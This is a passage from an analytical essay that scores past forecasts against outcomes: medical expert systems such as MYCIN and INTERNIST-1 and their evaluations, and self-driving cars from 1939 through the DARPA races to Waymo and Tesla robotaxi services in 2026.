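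Each rule also has a number for how strongly the evidence supports its conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the combined strength is

a + b(1 − a)

so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to make 0.8. The program accepts a conclusion when its score passes a threshold. Because specialists judge these strengths themselves, nobody has to count how often each finding occurs in each disease, as the Leeds program required.

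Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked. The program prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, as did five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a trainee doctor and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, mixed up the ten prescriptions for each case and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer.

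| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) |
| Trainee doctor | 36 (45%) |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and there were only ten cases. This is good evidence that the program was as good as the best specialist, but weak evidence that it was better. Its 65% score also partly reflects disagreement among the judges. In one of the three cases where MYCIN didn't win a majority, four judges would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four wanted to add a second drug.

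Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the treatable infection the patient turned out to have. MYCIN's would have worked in all ten cases, as did the treatment the patients actually received. But the hospital doctors achieved this partly by prescribing more drugs. In six cases they used two or three when one or none would have been enough.

The test assessed treatment advice, but diagnosis was a large part of the problem. In six of the cases, no organism was visible in the spinal fluid, so prescribers had to infer the likely cause from the rest of the summary.

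### INTERNIST-1 on published cases

The Leeds program and MYCIN each covered a small area, but INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered most of internal medicine. Its designers stored a profile of findings for each disease and used three kinds of number to rate how often a finding occurs in the disease, how strongly it should make a doctor suspect the disease, and how much it matters that a diagnosis explains it. A high fever, for example, needs explaining more than a mild backache does.

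INTERNIST-1 gave a disease points for the findings it explained and subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for important findings it left unexplained. An earlier program had treated all diseases as alternatives to one another, so it performed badly when a patient had two at once. INTERNIST-1 grouped the diseases that were alternative explanations for the same findings and put the others aside for later.

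In 1982 its developers, Miller, Pople and Myers, tested it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which contained 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program identified 25, the patients' hospital doctors identified 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal identified 35. Coming that close to the hospital doctors across such a broad field was arguably more impressive than beating doctors on seven kinds of abdominal pain. But the developers concluded the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

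### Why good test results rarely led to use

MYCIN never went into routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that it ran only in a research setting and needed further evaluation. The 1979 test partly answered their question about reliability, but Yu and colleagues still did not know whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve care, or what its costs and legal consequences would be.

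One practical problem was that people had to enter the data by hand. A MYCIN consultation was a series of questions on a screen, and *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* begins by explaining how to end each answer and correct typing errors. At the eight English hospitals that used the Leeds program in the 1980s, de Dombal and colleagues encouraged doctors to consult the computer about 7,757 patients. Doctors operated it for 44.5% of these patients, and research assistants for another 29.6%. Of the 76 users who answered a survey afterwards, 30% said the system took too much time when they were busy. Dislike of computers was a smaller problem, since 94% thought the system should be more widely available.

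Much of the benefit in the trial came from recording the findings properly. Before the system arrived, the first doctor to see a patient was right in about 46% of cases. In the hospitals that compared different versions of the system, a structured paper form alone raised this to 57%, and the form and computer together raised it to 65%. The form therefore produced more than half of the improvement. Where doctors also received regular reports on their own accuracy, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

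Even large benefits could fade when a trial ended. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that during the original Leeds trial, the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figure rose back towards its old level. De Dombal and his colleagues suggested that doctors had improved partly because of constant feedback and the discipline of describing each case to a computer.

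The Leeds program was also much less accurate in other hospitals.

| Where the program was tested | Program alone | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|
| One surgical unit in Leeds, 1972 | 91.8% | 79.6%, most senior clinician |
| Eight English hospitals, 1986 | 68.2% | 45.6%, first doctor to see the patient |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 | 48 to 59% | 65% |

Bayes' theorem explains one way this can happen. In the earlier example, a patient with both findings had a 77% chance of appendicitis when 30 patients in 100 had the disease. If only 10 in 100 have it at another hospital, the same findings give a chance of 47%. A program that still uses the first hospital's figures will diagnose appendicitis too often there. Using data from more places does not fully solve the problem, because the average may not describe any one hospital well. The English trial compared each patient with 6,000 others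 from 13 countries. The findings in that trial also came from junior doctors, whereas registrars had supplied them in 1972.

The Scottish results come from *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989), which tested the program on 6,962 cases. An amended version of the program was slightly more accurate, at 56 to 62%, but still less accurate than the doctors. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His evidence doesn't fully support this, because a program that is less accurate than a doctor can still catch some of the doctor's mistakes. Doctors in the English trial improved when they worked with the program, but only to 65.3%, almost exactly what the Scottish doctors achieved without it. The program may mainly have brought inexperienced doctors up to an ordinary standard, although this comparison is rough because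 the patients differed.

Expert systems had a different weakness. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explained that rules look independent but affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so whoever writes them has to anticipate how each rule will interact with all the others. With 500 rules there are nearly 125,000 possible pairs. New knowledge often interfered with existing knowledge, so a program could become less reliable as it grew. The three researchers thought the rules captured what experts do on the surface, but not why they do it.

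Disease profiles also did not allow for diseases that change over time or appear in an unusual form, or whose signs are altered by another disease or by earlier treatment. Researchers therefore began to build programs that linked causes to effects in the body. Such a program could work out that a patient had not lost enough blood to account for severe anaemia, and then check for another source of bleeding or a laboratory error. But this detailed reasoning was too slow to be practical, even on the fast computers of the time, unless the program used it only for difficult cases.

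Doctors also remained legally and professionally responsible for their patients. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought it unreasonable to expect a doctor to rely on a program that could not justify its conclusions, and the profile-matching programs could not. This argument is sound but incomplete, since doctors did not adopt MYCIN either, even though it could explain its reasoning.

In 1991 the same concern arose about a newer kind of program, the neural network, which learns from examples. *The AI doctor will see you now* describes one that detected heart attacks better than doctors did among 331 patients with chest pain in San Diego. Its developer said only that it might be a valuable aid. An accompanying editorial discussed doctors' reluctance to trust a "black box", but compared the program to an experienced doctor's intuition, which can be just as hard to explain.

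Finally, the programs did not fit well with what doctors wanted. INTERNIST-1's database could list diseases to consider, but the list was usually too long to narrow the search much. It was more useful for checking that the doctor had not forgotten anything. *Medical Applications of Computers* (1984) argued that much of what happens between doctor and patient cannot be described precisely, and that computers were unlikely to change that part of the work.

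### The expert-system boom

Interest in expert systems grew quickly while doctors were not using them. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the British government responded with their own programmes.

Most of the commercial successes were outside medicine, even though the pioneering work on rule-based systems had been medical. Companies used the programs to find faults in telephone lines, plan maintenance at power stations and, as with R1, configure computers. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits argued that the programs succeeded there because these fields are limited and a program can be useful in them without being nearly perfect. A telephone company can tolerate a missed fault much more easily than a hospital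 can tolerate a misdiagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about narrow commercial systems like these, although he calls the evidence mixed. The historian Daniel Crevier remembered that general intelligence still seemed many years away, while programs that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task were suddenly "on the horizon". A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and none seems to have had much to do with expert systems. As evidence against Muehlhauser's view, a 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. Muehlhauser dismisses this as a hook, because the rest of the article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

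If he is right, the disappointment with expert systems is poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, since few people were making them. It is better evidence that narrow systems can also take much longer to develop than their supporters expect.

Several leading researchers questioned the excitement while it was still growing. In the 1982 article, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, as had happened before. A second *Fortune* article, in 1984, reported that Marvin Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. It also described a hope that medical specialists would pool their knowledge in a system better than any doctor, and judged, vaguely but correctly, that such developments were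 almost certainly "years and years away".

In the same year Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, opened a panel discussion by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had worked in the field for more than about four years. Some of the people who knew the technology best were therefore more pessimistic than its investors. McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding.

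### The forecast revised in 1987, and the programs of 1994

By 1987, more than halfway to the date Schwartz had chosen, few if any programs were acting as consultants to doctors. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought it still seemed possible, if research continued, that a range of programs able to "greatly assist the physician" would be available by 2000, but highly unlikely that this would happen much earlier. Unlike I. J. Good, who had responded to slow progress by moving his dates, Schwartz kept his date and reduced the forecast from an entirely new role in medicine to the availability of useful programs.

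The best check on the new forecast came in 1994, when Berner and colleagues compared the diagnostic programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (a descendant of INTERNIST-1) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* describes DXplain as a body of medical knowledge that doctors could access over a national computer network.

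Berner and colleagues tested diagnostic programs on 105 difficult cases, based on real patients, that ten expert doctors had supplied. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on a program's list of possible diagnoses in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, each program listed fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, and most of its suggestions were irrelevant. But each also added about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. The researchers advised that only doctors who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest should use the programs.

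The comparison did not test unaided doctors on the same cases, so it cannot show that the programs matched them. It does show that several programs were available six years before 2000. It is doubtful that they could "greatly assist" a doctor, because typically a third or more of their lists left out the correct diagnosis. On the strict reading, the 1987 forecast was too early, like the one it replaced. The forecast also said that nothing of the kind would arrive much before 2000, which was right.

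## Self-driving cars from 1939 to 2009

By the end of 1995, experimental cars had steered themselves for thousands of miles on public motorways, always with a person ready to take over. If a demonstration counts as meeting the forecast, the RAND panel's date of 2002 for automated highways and car autopilots was therefore too late. General Motors' more famous vision was much too early. In 1939 the company showed the public a model of America in 1960, with motorways that would help control the cars on them.

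Most plans for self-driving cars before 1970 relied on equipment in the road to guide the car, so they required new roads. Cars that sense their surroundings can use existing roads, and the date when they first appeared is the wrong measure of how accurate those earlier plans were.

### Highways that would guide the cars

Visitors to General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the New York World's Fair rode in moving chairs past a huge model while a recorded voice described seven-lane motorways with speeds up to 100 miles an hour. According to a Federal Highway Administration history, experts in control towers were to tell drivers by radio when they could safely change lanes. In a film narration reproduced by Science Serving Society, radio also keeps the cars a safe distance apart automatically, and curved edges help drivers to stay in their lanes.

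The drivers of 1960 would still have had work to do, but the exhibit's designer, Norman Bel Geddes, hoped to change that. In *Magic Motorways* (1940), he wrote that he wanted cars that were safe even with the driver's hands off the wheel, because he blamed human failure for nine accidents in ten. His model was the railways, where engineers divided the track into sections and wired the rails so that a train following another too closely could be made to stop automatically. He thought radio beams or an electrical conductor in the road could control cars in a similar way, but every car would have to carry the equipment.

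He wrote that he had chosen the date of 1960 "arbitrarily", and that engineers could build the system straight away. He was too confident, at least about the automatic controls, because General Motors did not demonstrate an electrically guided car until about 1959.

For that test, engineers buried a wire in the road and fitted two pickup coils to the front of a car. A current in the wire produced a magnetic field, and the coils received equal signals when the car was centred over the wire. If the car drifted to one side, the signals differed, and the steering turned to make them equal again.

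Lawrence Hafstad, who ran General Motors' research laboratories, described the test to *National Geographic* in 1969 and said a more recent system could also slow the car, or stop it until the road was clear. He considered automated highways "technically feasible today", but said everyone would have to agree on one system before anybody installed the first mile. The article's writer, Fredric Appel, promised readers that "in your lifetime" they would read the newspaper while their car drove itself towards the city at 90 miles an hour. A reader who was 20 in 1969 is 77 in 2026, so Appel's forecast could still come true.

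The Futurama exhibit showed a national network carrying ordinary traffic. No country has built one, so as a forecast of that network, the exhibit's date was at least 66 years too early. The date was almost exactly right if it is taken as a forecast of a demonstration.

### McCarthy's automatic chauffeur

John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth conference, wanted to put the intelligence in the car instead. In *Computer Controlled Cars* (1971), he objected that buried cables cannot detect dogs, children, potholes or objects that have fallen off trucks. He proposed an "automatic chauffeur", a car with a television camera and a computer that would take its passengers to any destination they typed in. It would need no changes to the roads, so the first buyer would benefit even if nobody else bought one. It could also travel empty, for example to go home after taking someone to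 work.

McCarthy estimated when the equipment would become affordable, but not when the car would be finished. A suitable computer then cost $400,000 to $800,000 and needed a large van to carry it. He guessed that ten years of progress would cut the price to a tenth, and that mass production would cut it to a third of that, or roughly $13,000 to $27,000. This would make the system a luxury item by about 1981. After another five to ten years, the system might only double the price of a car.

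The electronics also had to run a thousand times longer between failures, which he expected to take 10 to 15 years. When he added comments to *Computer Controlled Cars* in 1995, he thought reliability had just about reached this level, so by his own judgement the estimate was 9 to 14 years too early.

McCarthy thought that the driving programs would probably take longest to develop and that the time required was "very difficult to predict". His laboratory at Stanford had a vehicle that could follow a white line, with a radio link to a computer elsewhere. A program that could replace a chauffeur would have to recognise people, animals, traffic police, shadows and cardboard boxes, among many other things. Because McCarthy gave no date for the programs, his essay cannot be scored as a forecast of driverless cars. He was wise not to give one, since a date based on his estimates for the equipment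 would have fallen in the 1980s.

He may still have underestimated the computing power required. He expected a computer like the PDP-10, a large machine of the period, to be fast enough, and in 1995 he still thought it might be. Stanley, a car that won a desert race in 2005, carried six computers, each thousands of times as fast as a PDP-10. A better program might have needed less computing power, but nobody has written one.

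McCarthy also calculated how much testing a car would need before people could trust it without a driver. Showing that it was five times as safe as a human driver would take about 25,000 car-years of driving. He didn't explain the figure, but it fits the death rate at the time. About 50,000 people a year died on US roads, and the country had roughly 100 million vehicles, so there was one death for every 2,000 car-years. In 25,000 car-years, human drivers would cause 12 or 13 deaths and a car five times as safe would cause two or three, a large enough difference to detect. If each car covers 10,000 miles a year, the test requires 250 million miles.

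He expected large sums of money to be needed only after someone had demonstrated "spectacular though unreliable performance". The field developed roughly as he expected, although it took more than 30 years to achieve that performance.

### Cars with a person at the wheel

Seeing the road was the hard part, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. The table lists the main tests from 1987 to 2007.

| Test | Distance | What the machine controlled | Main limits |
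|---|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's van, 1987 | About 12 miles | Steering and speed | The motorway was closed to other traffic |
| Dickmanns's Mercedes, 1995 | About 1,000 miles | Steering, speed and lane changes | Motorways only, and a person took over for about 5% of the distance |
| Carnegie Mellon's minivan, 1995 | 2,849 miles | Steering | A person worked the pedals throughout and steered 1.3% of the time |
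| San Diego demonstration, 1997 | 7.6 miles | Steering and speed | Special lanes, with no ordinary traffic |
| Desert race, 2004 | 7 of 142 miles (best entry) | Everything | No entry finished |
| Desert race, 2005 | 132 miles | Everything | The organisers supplied the route, and there was no ordinary traffic |
| Urban race, 2007 | 55 miles | Everything | A closed course with no pedestrians or traffic lights |

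In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had a van that drove itself slowly up a narrow path in a park. It carried four people, several computers and an extra generator. The US Department of Defense paid for the work because it wanted robot vehicles for the Army.

Going faster was difficult because the computers were slow. At 60 miles an hour a car covers 88 feet every second, so a computer that needs several seconds to analyse each picture is no use. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, got around this by having the computer examine only a small part of each picture. His program kept a running estimate of the shape of the road and the motion of the van, and predicted where the edges of the lane would appear next. It checked small areas around those points, then used any error in the prediction to correct its estimate. In 1987 his van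 reached about 60 miles an hour this way. If that drive counts as the first demonstration of an autopilot, RAND's date was 15 years too late.

In 1995 Dickmanns's team tested a much improved system in a Mercedes saloon on a drive between Munich and Odense in Denmark. The car followed other vehicles, changed lanes to overtake and exceeded 100 miles an hour in Germany. The longest stretch without human help was about 98 miles. It still sometimes failed at roadworks, and its designers had not equipped it for the crossings and pedestrians of town streets.

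In the same year, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan fitted with a portable computer and a video camera. Their figure of 98.7% covers only steering, while Dickmanns's 95% is for a Mercedes that could also brake for traffic. Carnegie Mellon added automatic control of the throttle and brakes within two years.

Neither drive came close to showing that a car could operate without a person. The 1.3% share amounts to roughly 37 miles on this trip, and a single mistake in any of those miles could have caused a crash. McCarthy's safety test would have required about 88,000 such crossings.

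The San Diego demonstration of August 1997 included both vehicles guided by the road and vehicles that could see where they were going. A 1991 law had called for a prototype automated highway by 1997, and engineers met that target. Workers embedded thousands of magnets in the motorway for specially equipped vehicles to follow. Carnegie Mellon's two cars, two buses and minivan needed no changes to the road. They passed one another, changed lanes and communicated to avoid obstacles. The demonstration also included driving in tight formation.

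The programme lost its funding despite good results. According to Carnegie Mellon, the US Secretary of Transportation rode in one of the buses, congratulated everyone and announced that budget cuts had ended it.

A year earlier Michael Doble, a technology manager at General Motors, had predicted that by 2012 cars would not need the magnets. People would tell the car where to go and not touch the wheel or throttle until they reached a parking spot. He was eight years too early if the driverless Phoenix taxis of 2020 count, and further off if he meant a car that people could own and use anywhere without watching the road. He also expected satellite positioning and dead reckoning (working out a position from speed and direction) to be enough, but those methods only locate the car and cannot detect a child in front of it.

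McCarthy separated these goals more clearly in his 1995 comments. He thought that driving on motorways with few entrances was much easier than doing everything a chauffeur does, and that systems that did only this would still need a driver in the car. He also thought that an automatic chauffeur would be much easier to make for aeroplanes than for cars, because avoiding obstacles is far simpler in the air.

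### The military goal for 2015

Congress, too, seems to have expected aircraft to come first. *Public Law 106-398* (2000), approved that October, set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) reports that the law also set a goal of one-third for deep-strike aircraft by 2010. Senator John Warner, a former secretary of the Navy, had proposed both targets, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts*.

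The goal for ground vehicles was easier than it may sound, because the law referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A vehicle that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted. Some later descriptions of the goal are broader. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as 30% of all Army vehicles, which would include ordinary trucks.

In 2002 a National Academies committee found it unclear whether unmanned vehicle technology could develop quickly enough for a new Army programme that might need it as early as 2010. AFCEA, a military electronics association, reported on the study and described autonomous ground vehicles as still beyond existing technology. These doubts were justified, since the programme ended in 2009 without fielding a fleet of unmanned vehicles.

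Others treated the deadline as a business opportunity. Kairos Autonomi, which made kits for converting vehicles into robots, started in 2006 to help industry meet the goal, according to its *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD*.

The Army missed the target by a wide margin. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Unmanned vehicles had been useful for certain jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs, but the small robots that do this are not combat vehicles.

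The Army later began to develop robotic combat vehicles to scout ahead of crewed ones and protect their flanks. Even these were to have human operators riding in other vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. Less than one-third of the combat fleet is unmanned in 2026, so Congress's target date was at least 11 years too early. Congress may have chosen an ambitious date to speed up the work, so the goal is not quite a forecast. But Congress presumably thought the goal was achievable in the 15 years it allowed.

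### The DARPA races

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised races for driverless vehicles partly to help meet the 2015 goal. Nobody was allowed to ride in the vehicles or steer them remotely, so the races set a stricter standard for self-driving than the goal did.

In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. Carnegie Mellon's entry went furthest but got stuck after a little over seven miles, about 5% of the course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a different desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's faster entry.

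DARPA gave each team a detailed list of positions along the route shortly before the start, so Stanley's main task was to stay on passable ground rather than find a route. Lasers on the roof measured the shape of the ground nearby, which showed where it was smooth enough to drive. The program then searched the camera image for similar-looking ground beyond the lasers' range, which allowed the car to go faster. It kept relearning what safe ground looked like as the desert changed.

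A forecast based on the first race would have been far too pessimistic about the technology 19 months later. The second result could make people too optimistic, because a desert track has no oncoming traffic, junctions or pedestrians.

DARPA's race of November 2007 included some of what was missing. The vehicles drove around a disused air base in California alongside each other and cars with human drivers. They had to obey traffic rules, merge, park and take turns at junctions. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon's team won, with Stanford second. Two of the other vehicles collided at low speed. DARPA staff could stop any vehicle by remote control, so even in this race the vehicles were supervised.

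### Levy and Murnane's left turn

Three years before that race, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard for computers to take over. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they argued that computers are best at tasks people can describe with explicit rules. Much of what a driver does depends on recognising patterns, which people do without being able to explain how.

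Levy and Murnane's example was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to make sense of the approaching cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and perhaps a police officer directing traffic. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that could reproduce the driver's behaviour. They gave no date, and they limited the claim by calling the problem enormously difficult "at present" and making an exception for highly structured situations.

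In 2007, the cars in DARPA's urban race had to turn left across moving traffic. Programmers handled this partly with the kind of explicit rules that Levy and Murnane had found hard to imagine. Suppose a car needs six seconds to complete the turn, and the nearest oncoming car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second. The gap must be at least 6 × 44 = 264 feet, plus a safety margin. The rule is simple because lasers and radar can measure distance and speed directly. Human drivers have to judge both by eye, so the way they make the turn was a poor guide to how a machine would do it.

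However, the race course had no traffic lights and no police officer waving cars through, both of which were in their example. McCarthy had already written in 1971 that computer-driven cars would be unable to obey a police officer's spoken instructions. He thought the police would need a digital system to communicate with them.

Levy and Murnane were right about the technology of 2004, when the best driverless vehicle in DARPA's race could not get through eight miles of empty desert. But the turn was a poor example of a lasting obstacle, because machines could make it on a closed course within three years. Their broader point, that computers would not easily replace truck drivers, has held up much longer. Driverless taxis took another 13 years to reach the public, and people still do most of the world's driving in 2026.

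## Self-driving cars since 2010

Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 and hired engineers who had led teams in the DARPA races. Over the next ten years Google, Tesla and several carmakers and taxi firms gave dates for driverless cars, mostly between 2017 and 2021. A driverless taxi service opened to the public in 2020, so forecasts of only that much by then were correct. Most of the companies promised more, such as a service in dense cities or a million cars, and their dates were at least three years too early.

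### Six promises

| Who and when | What they promised | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | The public could ride near Phoenix from 2017 with a person at the wheel, and from 2020 without one |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Tesla began carrying passengers with no supervisor in the car in 2026 |
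| Ford, 2016 | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals, working in a taxi service | 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | People still drive most Lyft rides in 2026 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
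| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in Texas, its main market, in November 2026 |

Brin's promise is the hardest to score because he did not say what "experience" meant. He got the year right if a ride with a person ready to take over counts, but he was three years too early if the driver's seat has to be empty.

Musk's figure of a million was less strange than it looks now, because he was counting cars that Tesla's customers already owned or would soon buy. He expected a software update to turn them into taxis, but the software did not work well enough.

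These six promises were typical of the period. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has kept a list of 20 dated predictions that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that none came true. His standard is strict, but only a few would count as true under a looser one.

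### Rare situations and other road users

The cars in the 2007 race could already follow a lane, obey a stop sign and turn across traffic. Most of the work since then has gone into rare situations, which a large fleet meets often. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). At that rate, its cars would have met a situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles three or four times a day.

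Self-driving cars that run the same software have the same weaknesses, so they can all get stuck at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes at different times. This happened to Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city.

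Another difficulty is predicting what other people will do. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried to squeeze past a delivery truck on the steep street outside his house. The driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the side of the truck. Brooks had to walk at the car three times to make it back up before it turned round. He thinks any human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have found another way. He suspects that a remote worker redirected the car, but he could not confirm this.

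Self-driving software can crash even when it has perfect information about its surroundings. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator with realistic traffic and uses it to test the planning part of Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program. The program was given the exact position of everything around it and the state of every traffic light, so it did not have to detect anything itself. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. No large taxi service uses Autoware, and commercial systems are certainly far better. But the test shows that solving perception, the main obstacle in the 1980s and 1990s, leaves a large problem unsolved.

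### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A company that believes its car is safe still has to show it, and deaths are too rare to count quickly. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate for 2022 as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the death rate per mile λ. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it would cover m miles without a death is

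e^(−λm)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, we need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

m = ln(20) / λ = 3.0 / 0.0000000134 ≈ 224 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 45 years to cover that distance, and a single death during that time would lengthen the test. McCarthy's 1971 estimate, for a slightly different test, works out at nearly the same distance, 250 million miles.

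A small improvement is much harder to prove. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 67 deaths with human drivers and 54 with the fleet. Chance alone makes a count of 67 vary by about 8, its square root, so a gap of 13 is only just large enough for 95% confidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. The increase amounts to about 200 million miles a year, and at that rate 5 billion miles would take 25 years. The company also keeps changing its software, so the early miles would be evidence about older versions.

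Counting less serious crashes gets around this problem because they happen far more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argued that 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators on board, were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of street where Waymo operates, roughly 280 times the national death rate. A fleet with no injury crashes would therefore need only about 800,000 miles to pass the same test.

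The shortcut is valid only if a car that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones. This is plausible, but a car could reliably avoid minor crashes in town and still, on rare occasions, make a fatal mistake at 65 miles an hour.

### The operating domain

A company can avoid many of the rare situations by choosing where and when its cars drive. Waymo opened its first driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide streets, little rain and almost no snow. It could map every street in advance and keep the cars off motorways. Waymo could therefore offer rides to the public without solving driving in general, which may or may not require general intelligence.

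The same approach has slowed the service's spread, because each new city needs maps, testing, depots and often a permit. Waymo was in three US cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end of it. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Denver gets heavy snow, so the coming winter will be a useful test of how well the cars handle it.

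The operating domain can also shrink. Waymo began taking passengers on motorways in 2025 and by late 2026 had stopped doing so everywhere.

### Driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California, Hubbard's figures show a record 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but rides for the July to September quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter. Waymo's cars had no passenger on board for 47.9% of their miles that quarter.

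Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Waymo covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, which is still only about one in every 16,000 miles driven in those six months.

Tesla's newer service runs in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, and in the San Francisco area with a safety supervisor in the car, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Most of its Texas cars are modified versions of an ordinary Tesla. The rest are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September. About 573 were on the road there by November, and they do not run late at night.

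The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an audit of the Cybercab almost at once. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA wants to know how Tesla decided that a car without the usual controls meets rules written for cars that have them. Such an audit does not mean that NHTSA has found anything wrong, as Abraham (2026) notes in *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*.

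Tesla reported eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on NHTSA's data. Four involved driverless taxis moving at less than 5 miles an hour, and nobody was hurt. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, one of which was travelling at 53 miles an hour. Without the number of miles driven, these counts cannot show whether the Cybercab is safer than a human driver.

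In November Tesla also began taking orders for the Cybercab from a small number of invited customers, at $29,990 plus $299 a month. The Cybercab is close to McCarthy's automatic chauffeur because people can own it and never drive it. But owners will be able to use it only in Tesla's service areas, so it will not take them to every address they might choose.

Amazon's Zoox also uses vehicles without steering wheels. It operates in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the San Francisco service was "still not really available to the public".

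Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China. Baidu said in late 2025 that it was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week, which made it comparable in size to Waymo at the time.

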